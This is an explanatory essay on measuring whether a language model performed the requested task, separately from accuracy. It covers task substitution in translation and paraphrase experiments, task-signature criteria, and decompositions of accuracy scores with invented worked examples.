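# Measuring which task a language model performed, as distinct from how accurately it performed

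## What does it mean to ask which task a language model performed?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Researchers test one by giving it many instructions and scoring its responses. The score measures how good the responses are, but researchers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model attempted the task in the instruction.

Take a researcher who needs maths problems in Chinese and has plenty of them in English. She tells a model to translate one. The model solves the problem instead and returns the solution, in English or in Chinese. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, describe this mishap. Suppose she passes the response to an ordinary translation scorer such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a response shares with a human translation and turns the count into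 a number from 0 to 100. A worked solution shares very few of them, so the scorer records a bad translation. But the model produced no translation at all, and its arithmetic may be perfectly good. (The maths case is one of the milder ones. Among models no newer than 2024, Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept to the translation for 96% of maths problems, but for only 7% of longer passages that ended in a question.)

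In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six models translate Manchu, a critically endangered language of Northeast China, into English. The smallest model, Llama3-1B, got a BLEU score of 0.27. When the researchers read its output, they found that it often ignored the instruction, and that the translation was hard to pick out or missing entirely. The score therefore combines poor translations with responses that contain no translation, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

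### Instructions, inputs and scores

The instruction states what to do, for example "Translate the following text into Chinese". The input is the text to do it to, such as the maths problem in the opening case. A model receives both as one stretch of text, and when the input itself looks like an instruction, the model may act on it. Hwang and colleagues saw this happen even when the two parts had separate labels.

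Researchers sometimes find that a model performed the wrong task even when they were not looking for this. *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* (2025) describes a team using Google's 2024 model Gemini-1.5-pro to translate a set of user requests into Russian. One request was to "offer a plain-English interpretation for id 201". Instead of translating the request, the model asked in English for the text so that it could translate and interpret it. The team classified this as a failure to interpret the task and listed mistranslated terms separately. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) reports having to tell its model explicitly to translate a reading test without answering the questions in it.

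Accuracy is the share of responses that give the correct answer. To compute it, a researcher first has to extract the answer from each response, usually with a parser, which applies a fixed rule such as "take the first number" or "look for the word *positive*". Parsers take little compute and are consistent, but they break easily. In *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025), about 66% of responses wrapped the translation in extra text when the prompt contained no worked examples, which made the translation difficult to extract. With ten examples in the prompt, the figure fell to 0.18%.

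When a fixed rule isn't enough, researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that labels or scores the first one's response. The judge follows written instructions, and the meaning of its labels depends on them. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) instructs its judge to return "true" only if the model openly states that the wording or meaning of a question is confusing. The judge must return "false" for arithmetic mistakes, wrong answers and wrong restatements of the question. Its labels therefore capture stated confusion, but not misreadings that the model doesn't acknowledge.

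In a paraphrase experiment, the researcher keeps the inputs fixed, rewords the instruction in a way meant to leave the task unchanged, and compares the scores. Keeping the task unchanged takes work. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which studies robots that act on written instructions, starts with an order to move a certain black bowl onto a plate and generates many rewordings with new vocabulary, new sentence structures, or typing errors. A judge model then compares each rewording with the original order, given only those two texts. A second filter removes rewordings whose meaning is too far from the original, as estimated by a numerical measure of sentence similarity.

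Such an experiment usually produces a table of gains and losses. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives one for Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. Rewordings that changed the syntax raised its average score on dialogue generation by 19.4% and lowered it on question answering by 10.7%. The drop could mean that the model answered the questions worse, that on some prompts it did something other than answer them, or that it answered in a form the scorer could not use, but the percentages don't show which.

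### Two questions about one response

The requested task is the one given in the instruction, which the experimenter fixes before reading any response. The performed task is the one the response carries out, correctly or not. Task substitution occurs when the two differ. This is separate from how well the response carries out its task, since a response can do the wrong task very well.

In an invented experiment, the instruction is "Label this review positive or negative" and the input is an invented review, "The kettle leaked from the first day, and the shop took three weeks to answer my email." The correct label is negative. The experimenter rewords the instruction as "Say how the reviewer feels" and collects responses. Some give only a label, some describe an emotion and some summarise the review. Her parser looks for the word "positive" or "negative" and counts a response as wrong if it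 finds neither.

| Invented response to "Say how the reviewer feels" | Performed task | Done well? | Parser's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative. | Labelling | Yes | Correct |
| Positive. | Labelling | No | Wrong |
| Frustrated and let down. | Describing an emotion | Yes | Wrong |
| The kettle leaked and the shop was slow to reply. | Summarising | Yes | Wrong |

Three of the four responses get the same mark, but only "Positive." shows a model misjudging the review. "Frustrated and let down" is not a label, although a reader could immediately infer the label from it and might even say that the model understood the review better than a one-word answer would show. An experimenter who counted it as a label without saying so would be changing the requested task after seeing the responses.

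Scores can also be misleadingly high. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* that COMET, a widely used neural scorer for translations, does not penalise output in the wrong language. A model that returns good Russian when asked for Ukrainian may therefore score highly, even though it performed a different task from the one requested.

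### From intention to response

Between what an experimenter wants and what she gets back lie several steps. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, study messages that one language model sends to another, and they write the steps as a chain that fits a human experimenter equally well:

requested task → wording → reconstructed task → response

The reconstructed task is the task the model takes itself to have been given, though this need not imply that the model has beliefs or a point of view. Yang and colleagues treat it as a hidden quantity and estimate it from behaviour, by asking the model in a separate multiple-choice question which task the message sets. They keep separate counts of failures to reconstruct the task and failures to carry it out.

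The first step that can go wrong is putting the task into words, which happens before the model is involved. "Say how the reviewer feels" doesn't mention any labels, so a person who had never seen the original instruction might well answer "frustrated", and would be right to. If a model gives that answer, it still counts as task substitution by the definitions above, because the experimenter fixed the requested task beforehand, but the fault is in her paraphrase. Filters like those in the robot study are meant to catch such rewordings before any model responds to them.

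The next step is from the wording to the reconstructed task. The failure in the opening case probably happened here, since the wording was clear and the model still treated the maths problem as something to solve. The researcher can't be certain, because the response is the only evidence. The model could have misread the instruction, or it could have been able to pick "translation" from a list of possible tasks but drifted into solving the problem once it began to write.

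A model can also reconstruct the right task and fail while carrying it out. Usually this is a plain error, such as the label "Positive" for the leaking kettle. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines a stranger form in robot models, using ten tasks that share an identical scene, so only the wording of the instruction distinguishes them. The experiment replaced the internal signal that a paraphrase had produced in the language part of the model with the signal from the original wording, and changed nothing else. The paper concludes that the correct task information survives the language part and that the part which plans the movements mishandles it. An observer watching the arm would most likely have said that the robot misunderstood the instruction. Locating the fault later in the chain required access to the model's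 internals, which users of commercial language models mostly lack.

Scoring can introduce further errors, such as when a parser misses an answer that the response contains. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) studied seven models of that period and found that some added commentary to their translations or refused to translate. Scoring that ignored this behaviour penalised the wordier models too heavily, and the ranking of the models changed considerably when the researchers excluded the passages that triggered it. Refusal rates can also depend on the prompt. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B refused at most 3% of requests to translate social media posts when the prompt contained no style guidelines. With guidelines, which included an instruction to keep the swearing, it refused up to 8%. Its translation scores also generally fell,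 and the paper cites the refusals as one reason for its poor results.

### Why the difference matters in practice

How a researcher should respond to a fall in a model's score depends on the cause. A clearer instruction may help if the model did a different task, but if it did the right task badly, an instruction won't supply the knowledge or skill it lacks.

Yang and colleagues measured both misread tasks and failed answers. They gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, 1,579 factual questions in original and rewritten forms. Rewriting cut the share of misread tasks from 4.16% to 2.31%, but the share of failed answers fell only from 59.33% to 58.33%. Nearly all the rewrites kept the question and added a line stating what kind of answer to give, such as the name of a fashion designer. That line helps a model that would otherwise have replied with a category, but not one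 that never learned the designer's name. Misreadings were rare even before rewriting, and the questions were short and simple, so the proportions may be quite different for longer instructions.

Translation experiments show the same pattern. Gemma-2-9B, a small 2024 model, tended to drop the lists of usernames at the start of social media posts. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* reports that guidelines to keep them raised its COMET score by up to about 9 points on one dataset, a large gain on that scale. The model could already copy usernames, but it could not translate some irregular spellings and slang, and the same guidelines did not help with those. Dictionary entries did help with missing knowledge when Pei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Manchu. The model scored 3.44 BLEU when simply asked to translate, and 7.55 when the prompt also included dictionary entries for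 the words in the sentence. When the prompt was already fuller, adding instructions to analyse the grammar before translating made the results slightly worse.

Schmidtová and colleagues added spelling mistakes, clumsy phrasing and slang to translation prompts for six models, then read samples of the output. Most of the lower scores came from responses that repeated the source sentence, explained word choices or tried to correct the prompt, while the translations themselves stayed fairly stable. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translation. Even prompts that no human could read frequently produced a valid translation, as long as the names of the two languages and the source sentence were intact. Schmidtová and colleagues infer that a model able to do a task needs only slight hints to perform it, and that if a handful of prompts fail, more work on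 the prompt is unlikely to help.

This is a sensible rule of thumb for translation, but the opening case shows its limit. A model that relies on slight hints can follow the wrong ones, and a maths problem is a strong hint that somebody wants it solved. GPT-4o can translate a passage that ends in a question, but it mostly did not. Clearer wording may not fix this. When Hwang and colleagues added a sentence telling Llama-3.1-70B to treat any question in the input as text and not to solve it, the share of responses that kept to translating passages ending in a question reached only 13%.

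## When do two responses count as different tasks?

Translating a maths problem and solving it are plainly different tasks, but many cases are less clear. A model asked for a label may add a sentence of explanation, and a model asked to proofread a letter may rephrase half of it. Two researchers who disagree about whether the task has changed will report different results from the same responses, so researchers need to state their criterion.

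### Two written criteria

In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang and colleagues needed such a criterion for their multiple-choice question, because the wrong options have to be tasks that really differ from the right one. When several prompt templates turn the same record into different prompts, they describe each task by a signature with five parts:

- the input fields that the model can see
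- any extra context
- the operation
- the meaning of the output
- the format or type of the output

Yang and colleagues apply the signature to instructions. To apply it to a response, a reader has to work out which instruction the response would be an attempt to follow. The table below does this for three responses from the invented experiment with the leaking kettle, where the requested task was to label a review as positive or negative.

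| Part of the signature | "Negative." | "Frustrated and let down." | "The kettle leaked and the shop was slow to reply." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input fields | The review | The review | The review |
| Extra context | None | None | None |
| Operation | Classify | Describe | Summarise |
| Meaning of the output | Whether the review is favourable | What the reviewer felt | What happened |
| Format | One of two words | A phrase | A sentence |

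The wrong label, "Positive.", would have the same entries as "Negative.", since correctness is not part of the signature.

Someone still has to judge which differences matter. Yang and colleagues sort pairs of tasks as equivalent, different, unclear, or variants that supply extra information. An invented example of such a variant is a prompt that also shows how many stars the reviewer gave, which makes the same question much easier to answer. They rank the pairs judged different by closeness in meaning only after this sorting, so that whether two tasks count as the same never depends on a numerical distance between texts.

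*Trace* (Alam, 2026) uses a stricter rule for another purpose. It is a set of 1,000 computer-generated tasks for training models to answer questions about images such as charts and game boards. Two task definitions count as the same task only if they match in the kind of scene, the program that computes the answer, the type of answer, and the scoring. The programs have to match step by step, so counting the shapes that are red and round is a different task from counting those that are red or round. Swapping one colour for another, or asking which group in a chart has the smallest spread instead of the largest, leaves the task the same.

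This last ruling suits a training set, but not a test of whether a model followed its instructions. By the same logic, translating into Russian and translating into Ukrainian would be the same task with a different language filled in. A model that returned Russian when asked for Ukrainian would then count as having performed the right task, even though the language was part of the request.

In other cases Alam's rule is too fine to apply to responses. Two geometry questions about the same kind of angle count as different tasks if their answers require different derivations, but a response that is a single number doesn't show the derivation. Alam can compare derivations because every task in *Trace* has an underlying program, which a task like "Say how the reviewer feels" lacks.

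The five-part signature is therefore the more practical criterion for ordinary text, but it omits scope, meaning how much of the input the response covers and how much it does beyond the request. Yang and colleagues include scope in a different check on rewritten messages. A rewrite passes only if it preserves the operation, target, scope, constraints, conditions and required output.

### Borderline responses

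Take the response "Negative. The kettle leaked and the shop was slow to reply." It contains the requested label, and the explanation only adds to it, so the response is on task but exceeds the requested scope. If the instruction had demanded a single word, the response would also have broken the format. (Whether a change of format alone makes a different task is a harder question, because the change may matter only to the parser.)

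Suppose instead that the model labels the review and then drafts an apology from the shop. The explanation supported the label, but the apology is a second task that nobody requested. A scheme with one category per response would be misleading whether it called this response on task or a substitution. A better scheme records separately whether the model performed the requested task and whether it added another. A person reading the response can skip the apology, but a program that publishes the model's full output will include it.

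A summary that covers only the first half of a text can be described as a bad summary of the whole text or a good summary of the first half. The simplest way to record it is "on task, incomplete scope", because the instruction named the whole text and the model did condense the part it covered. Before reading any responses, the researcher should decide how much of the text a summary must cover.

Proofreading that turns into rewriting is harder to classify, because the operation changes gradually while the input and format stay the same. Adding one needless synonym while correcting a letter is a small lapse in proofreading, but recasting every sentence is a different task, and there is no natural boundary between the two. A workable test is to check whether each edit corrects an error, then compare the share of edits that don't with a limit set in advance.

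Models sometimes make changes other than the one requested. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to reword short passages by changing only one feature. When told to change only the prepositions, DeepSeek also changed "nearby" to "in the vicinity". When asked to switch between active and passive voice, the models often added synonyms, dropped content, or rearranged the sentence without changing its voice.

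A refusal performs no operation on the input, so there is no performed task to compare with the requested one. Refusals lower the on-task rate, the share of all responses that perform the requested task. They need their own category, though, because counting them as task substitution would conflate declining with doing a different task.

A clarifying question also leaves the task undone, but it may be the best response available. A model told to "say how the reviewer feels" could reasonably ask whether the user wants a label or a description. Sometimes asking is part of the request. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a travel assistant prompt that tells the model to clarify any ambiguous preferences, so a model that answers a vague request with a question has followed the prompt.

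### How finely to divide tasks

Suppose the experimenter with the kettle review collects 100 responses to the original instruction, "Label this review positive or negative", and 100 to the rewording, "Say how the reviewer feels". The counts below are invented. Any statement of the reviewer's attitude counts as the requested task under the coarse scheme, but only a bare label counts under the fine scheme.

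| Kind of response | Original wording | Rewording | Coarse scheme | Fine scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 80 | 55 | On task | On task |
| Label with a reason | 18 | 20 | On task | Different task |
| Named emotion | 0 | 17 | On task | Different task |
| Summary | 2 | 8 | Different task | Different task |

The rewording raises the rate of task substitution from 2% to 8% under the coarse scheme and from 20% to 45% under the fine scheme. The experimenter could truthfully report an increase of 6 points or 25 points from the same responses. An intermediate scheme, which accepts a label with a reason but not a named emotion, gives an increase from 2% to 25%. Most of the disagreement about the effect of the rewording therefore depends on whether naming an emotion counts as labelling.

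Alam faced the same choice on a larger scale. Of the 1,000 tasks in *Trace*, 317 come in several versions, such as largest and smallest, and counting every version separately would give 1,475. Grouping the tasks by type of computation gives only 13 families, which overlap. Alam objects to splitting too finely because computations with many versions would then get more weight than the rest. But if different computations share a category, their average can hide that a model handles one and fails at another. Alam concedes that drawing the boundaries can still involve judgment.

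The right division depends on what the responses are for. A company that loads labels into a database needs to count named emotions separately from labels, since "frustrated" isn't a valid entry. A shop manager who wants to know whether customers are happy can use either. A substitution rate is therefore hard to interpret without the list of categories used to calculate it. Recording responses in fine categories and publishing the counts also makes sense, because readers can merge categories later but can't split them without the original responses.

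### Intention, wording and habit

The requested task can be defined by what the writer of the instruction intended, the literal meaning of its words, or what the model usually does with the original wording. For a clear instruction, these are the same. They might differ in an example from Yang and colleagues, in which a message in a medical triage system reads "prioritise urgent cases". One model may rank patients by the severity of their symptoms and another by how soon they need attention.

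Suppose the author meant severity, but the model usually ranks by time. The wording allows either ranking. Ranking by time again would match the model's habit but not the author's intention. If the model instead ranks by severity, perhaps because the message has been reworded, it does what the author wanted, but a researcher who uses habit as her reference would record a change of task.

Yang, Shi and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their travel prompt has smaller gaps. It doesn't mention entry requirements, so a seven-day itinerary for China that omits visas satisfies the literal request, but a developer who assumed a travel adviser would mention them would consider the response incomplete. This is a dispute about the scope of the task rather than, as in the triage example, about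 which operation to perform.

A model's habits are an unstable reference for judging whether a response is on task, although a researcher can measure them without asking anyone what they meant. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements for travel advice, code explanations and product descriptions, using models from 2024 and early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement more than 98% of the time even though the prompt had left it out. But how often models met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when it was omitted as when it was stated. Model updates also changed the defaults. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. Judging responses by habit could therefore change whether the same response counts as on task after a model update.

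A model that ignores its instructions also gets a perfect score on habit. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tests for this by keeping an agent's surroundings fixed, replacing its task with one for which its recorded action is wrong, and counting how often the agent repeats that action. If the agent picks the blue item both when the task calls for blue and when it calls for red, its behaviour is perfectly stable, but it isn't doing the second task.

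The instruction writer's intention is the better reference, as long as she writes it down before reading any responses and a reader can recover it from the original wording. If a reader can't recover it, the experiment tests how well the model guesses. When the original wording permits two tasks, she can accept both or rewrite the instruction. Spelling out every requirement does not fully solve the problem, since Yang, Shi and colleagues found that performance could drop by 19% as they specified more requirements.

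### When the paraphrase is at fault

Even if the original instruction is clear, a rewording may ask for something else. A model that follows such a rewording makes no error, but the experiment records a task substitution. If a third of the rewordings changed the task, a model that understood and followed every one would appear to abandon the requested task about a third of the time. A model less sensitive to wording might well appear to do so less often.

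A third of rewordings could plausibly change the task. For *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, which studies robots that follow written instructions, one author read 240 rewordings that a judge model had already passed, and judged that 78 of them (32.5%) changed the task. That author knew the hypotheses under test. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a far lower rate. Three annotators judged 328 pairs of instructions, and 319 (97.3%) set the same task. The two papers used different instructions and different readers, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from better rewordings and how much from more lenient reading.

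Faulty rewordings can easily look harmless. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), GPT-5 reworded robot instructions and three other models checked the results. A single objection was enough to discard a rewording. Many of the discarded rewordings were fluent and close to the original but changed something that mattered for judging the robot's performance.

Published validity rates also need careful reading, because they measure different things. In Chataigner and colleagues' work, annotators checked 4,452 rewordings, and the share they accepted ranged from 33.4% to 92.1%, depending on the kind of rewording and the model that wrote it. A rewording counted as valid only if it kept the meaning, sounded natural, and made only the kind of change requested, so the low figure doesn't mean that two thirds of those rewordings changed the meaning.

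Chataigner and colleagues also break the errors down by type, as percentages of the errors, not of all rewordings. Multiplying the share of rewordings that were invalid by the share of errors that concern meaning gives the share of all rewordings that changed the meaning, which is the relevant figure for task substitution. For GPT-4o's changes of voice, 66.6% were invalid and 31.3% of the errors concerned meaning, so about 21% of these rewordings changed the meaning. The "meaning changed" columns below give this figure.

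| Kind of rewording | GPT-4o: valid | GPT-4o: meaning changed | DeepSeek: valid | DeepSeek: meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82.2% | 2% | 65.0% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 76.7% | 9% | 62.3% | 20% |
| Active or passive voice | 33.4% | 21% | 38.5% | 11% |
| Formal style | 92.1% | 2% | 88.7% | 4% |
| African American English | 71.9% | 0% | 75.8% | 1% |

These may be underestimates, since a rewording filed under another type of error could also have changed the meaning. The results for synonyms are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed on them only slightly more often than expected by chance. DeepSeek wrote five synonym rewordings for each passage, and 97.5% of passages had at least one valid one, but an experimenter who used all five would be using many bad ones.

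These rates all measure how often GPT-4o and DeepSeek damaged short passages from a test of social bias when rewording them. The instruction stayed the same, so the rates don't measure how often rewording an instruction changes the task. In one passage, DeepSeek changed a candidate "for a software company" into a candidate "from a software company", and a similar slip in an instruction could send a model to the wrong file.

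*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) comes closer to the right question, since its annotators judged whether two wordings "ask the exact same thing". Its figures of 96.9% to 98.0% are the share of pairs on which the annotator and an automatic filter agreed, not the share that were valid. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports similar agreement, above 92%, but its numbers of pairs are identical to the first paper's for three of the question sets. The two papers probably draw on the same annotations and shouldn't count as independent support.

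The check on rewordings must also distinguish tasks as finely as the scheme for classifying responses does. "Say how the reviewer feels" would pass a coarse check, because both wordings ask about the reviewer's attitude. But if the experimenter then counts every named emotion as a different task, her own rewording has introduced the substitution.

After finding the faulty rewordings, a researcher can repeat the analysis without them. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* does this for OpenVLA, a robot model whose success rate on one set of tasks fell from 85.6% to 47.6% when a rewording replaced the instruction from its training. Nearly a third of the rewordings may have been faulty, but they don't explain the drop, because the estimated drop stayed within its original 95% interval when the analysis included only rewordings judged equivalent.

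## How can an accuracy score hide a change of task?

Once a researcher has excluded the faulty rewordings, a fall in accuracy must come from the model or the scoring. But the score doesn't show which task the model performed. When OpenVLA's success rate fell, the robot may have tried to move the object named in the instruction and failed, or it may have successfully moved a different one. The success rate counts both as failures.

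### The parts of an accuracy score

Suppose a researcher has read every response and recorded which task it performs. She can then sort the responses into groups, one for each task. Accuracy is the number of responses marked correct divided by the number of all responses, so each group adds its own correct responses to the total. A group's contribution is its share of all responses multiplied by the share of that group marked correct:

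accuracy = sum over tasks of (share of responses that perform the task × share of those responses that the scorer marks correct)

This is exact for any model and any test, as long as every response belongs to exactly one group. Refusals can form their own group.

In the invented experiment with the kettle review, 98 of 100 responses to the original wording contained a label, compared with 75 of 100 responses to the rewording. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct under both wordings, and the parser counts named emotions and summaries as incorrect. Accuracy then falls from 88.2% (0.98 × 90%) to 67.5% (0.75 × 90%), although the model is equally good at labelling reviews under both wordings.

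Two groups are enough for most purposes:

accuracy = (on-task rate × conditional accuracy) + (off-task rate × off-task credit)

Conditional accuracy is accuracy on the on-task responses only. Off-task credit is the share of off-task responses that the scorer marks correct. In the table below, a model starts at 90% accuracy and is tested on four invented paraphrases of its instruction.

| Wording | On-task rate | Conditional accuracy | Off-task credit | Accuracy |
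|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 90% | – | 90% |
| Paraphrase A | 80% | 90% | 0% | 72% |
| Paraphrase B | 100% | 72% | – | 72% |
| Paraphrase C | 90% | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Paraphrase D | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% |

Under paraphrase A, the model does a fifth of the items as some other task and is as accurate as before on the rest. Under paraphrase B, it always does the requested task, but less accurately. A researcher who sees only the 72% can't tell these cases apart, because she has one known number and three unknowns. More test items would make the 72% more precise but wouldn't help her distinguish the two cases.

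Paraphrase D shows how an accuracy score can hide a change of task when off-task responses are marked correct. On a multiple-choice test, a response that ignores the question may still contain the right letter. The more often this happens, the less accuracy falls when the model switches tasks. If 90% of off-task responses were marked correct, accuracy wouldn't fall at all.

Paraphrase C combines both problems, and accuracy falls by 18 points. Even when the on-task rate and conditional accuracy are both known, how much of the drop is attributed to each depends slightly on which is lowered first. If the on-task rate is lowered first, each accounts for 9 points. In the reverse order, conditional accuracy accounts for 10 points and the on-task rate for 8. A researcher who reports such a split should therefore say which order she used.

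The remedy is to measure the on-task rate separately. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), which studies how models represent instructions internally, does something close to this. It reports both the share of answers that exactly match the correct one and an "instructional accuracy", the share whose type is valid for the instruction, whether or not the answer is correct. If 50% of answers had a valid type and 40% were correct, the model would be right on 80% of the valid-type answers.

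The paper found instructional accuracy above 50% for most models on most tasks, and concluded that the models can follow these instructions. That threshold is low for interpreting accuracy, because a model just above it may be doing something else almost half the time. A model can also give a valid type of answer while doing the wrong task. For example, when asked for a review's sentiment, it could answer "positive" but have labelled the wrong sentence.

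### Which items remain

The on-task items under one wording may be easier or harder than those under another, so a difference in conditional accuracy between wordings may not reflect a difference in ability.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, half easy and half hard. With the original wording, the model performs the intended task on every item and correctly answers all the easy items and 80% of the hard ones. With a new wording, it performs some other task on 200 of the hard items and earns no credit for them. Its ability on the other 800 items is unchanged.

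| Items | Number | Correct, original wording | Correct, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, on task both times | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Hard, on task both times | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Hard, off task under the new wording | 200 | 160 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 740 |

Conditional accuracy rises from 90% (900 of 1,000) to 92.5% (740 of 800), so the new wording appears to make the model better at the task. If the model had instead gone off task on 200 easy items, conditional accuracy would have fallen to 87.5%. The on-task rate is 80% in both cases, and the model's ability is unchanged.

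Conditional accuracy can hide a real loss of ability in the same way. If the model got only 220 of the remaining 300 hard items right, its accuracy on them would have fallen from 80% to 73.3%, but its conditional accuracy would still be 90% (720 of 800).

The items on which a model abandons the task are rarely a random sample. GPT-4o, for example, translated nearly all of Hwang and colleagues' maths problems but very few of their passages that ended in a question. On a test with equal numbers of each, more than nine tenths of the on-task responses would be translations of maths problems, so conditional accuracy would measure almost nothing about how well the model translates the passages.

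The researcher can fix this by comparing the same items under both wordings. She keeps only the 800 items on which the model was on task both times. The model got 740 of them right under each wording, so the difference is zero, which is correct. She doesn't need to know which items are hard, because each item is compared with itself. The table also accounts for the whole fall in accuracy from 90% to 74%. All 16 points come from the 160 correct answers lost on the items she excluded.

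The comparison can't show how well the model would have done on those 200 items if it had stayed on task. The new wording might have greatly reduced its accuracy on them. The result therefore applies only to the remaining items, and the researcher should report how many were excluded and what they were like.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a related comparison on small models. Each model answers the same question twice, first under a standard instruction and then under one that asks for something other than the standard answer. A model that still gives the standard answer has not followed the second instruction. The raw rate of such answers is hard to compare across models, because a model that can't answer a question correctly is unlikely to give the standard answer under either instruction. The paper therefore counts only the questions that the model got right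 under the standard instruction.

Suppose one model can answer 60% of the questions and fails to follow the second instruction half the time, while another can answer 30% and never follows it. Both give the standard answer to 30% of all questions, but the first model fails to follow the instruction on 50% of the questions it can answer, and the second on 100%.

Choosing items because a model answered them correctly once can make rewording appear to lower accuracy when it has no effect. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering any item correctly, whatever the wording. If a researcher keeps only the items it got right the first time, its accuracy on them is 100% by construction. When she rewords those items and tests the model again, its accuracy will be about 90%. The same 10-point drop would occur if she repeated the original wording. Collecting several responses per item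 avoids the problem. So does choosing items by whether the response was on task, if that is fairly stable from one attempt to the next.

### When the average stays the same

Average accuracy can stay the same even when a model starts performing a different task on some items. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right. After a rewording, it performs another task on 100 items and gets them wrong. But the rewording also improves its accuracy on the other 900, and it now gets 800 of those right. Accuracy is 80% before and after, but a tenth of the responses no longer do what the instruction asks.

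Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give the clearest evidence that averages can conceal opposite changes. They didn't reword anything. They placed a long stretch of meaningless text, made of invented words, before each question, and checked whether the answers changed. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four sets:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects
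- GPQA, multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions at the edge of expert knowledge
- SimpleQA, short factual questions

Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. This gives a success rate for each question under both conditions. Averaging the changes lets gains and losses cancel, so Zhang and colleagues also average the size of the changes, ignoring direction, and call the result instability. A third measure is the average drop in success rate among the tenth of questions where it fell most.

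Even if the text had no effect, two sets of 20 answers would differ by chance, and a measure that ignores the direction of change counts every such difference as instability. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated the experiment using only answers given without the text, then subtracted the instability they found. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced the measured instability from 6.5 to 4.3 points. The table shows some of the corrected results, with changes in percentage points.

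| Model and question set | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Average loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, SimpleQA | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

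In the first row, GPT-4.1's average didn't change, but its success rate fell by about 20 points on the 50 or so worst-affected questions, and gains on other questions made up the loss. The last row shows that the average can also change.

Instability is the average size of the change in accuracy per question, whether up or down. A value of 4 could mean that 4% of questions went from always right to always wrong or the reverse, or that accuracy on every question shifted by 4 points. The results were closer to the first case, since the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

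A model that makes an arithmetic mistake on one attempt and not on the next also produces a flip, so none of this proves that the models changed task. Zhang and colleagues looked into the causes for GPT-5.4 on the questions whose success rate had changed by more than 20 points. A judge model compared right and wrong answers to the same question and put each error into one category. One category, "wrong problem", covers answers that misread the question, drop one of its conditions or address a different part of it.

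| "Wrong problem" as a share of errors | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that appeared with the added text | 6.3% | 4.8% | 19.4% | 0.8% |
| Errors that disappeared with the added text | 21.1% | 18.9% | 31.4% | 2.1% |

Most of the errors were of other kinds. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the new errors were calculation mistakes, and on SimpleQA nearly all were wrong facts. Oddly, answering the wrong problem was more common among the errors that the meaningless text removed than among those it introduced. The judge was told to consider "wrong problem" first and stop at the first category that fitted, so the shares for that category are probably too high, if anything. Many of the wrong-problem answers would count as a different task only under a scheme that divides tasks finely, because the model was still answering a question about the same material.

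Zhang and colleagues had three models label questions as ambiguous or incomplete, and found almost no correlation between these labels and the size of GPT-5.4's changes. If flips came mainly from models switching between two readings of a question, ambiguous questions should have flipped more.

Flips also appear when the wording changes. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on many rephrasings of the same problems. The worst-case score counts only problems the model got right under every phrasing, and the best-case score counts those it got right under at least one. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had a reported score of 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its worst-case score was 38.2% and its best-case score was 99.2%. Across all models and question sets, the average gap between the two scores was 74.7 points.

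These gaps can appear even if wording has no effect, because the worst case falls as the number of phrasings grows. A model with an independent 93.4% chance of success on each attempt would get all of 14 attempts right only about 38% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since some problems are harder than others, so this calculation doesn't show that chance alone produced the result. But the gap is meaningful only when compared with the gap from repeating a single phrasing. Like instability, the gap also doesn't show what the model did when it failed.

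### What paraphrase studies leave undetermined

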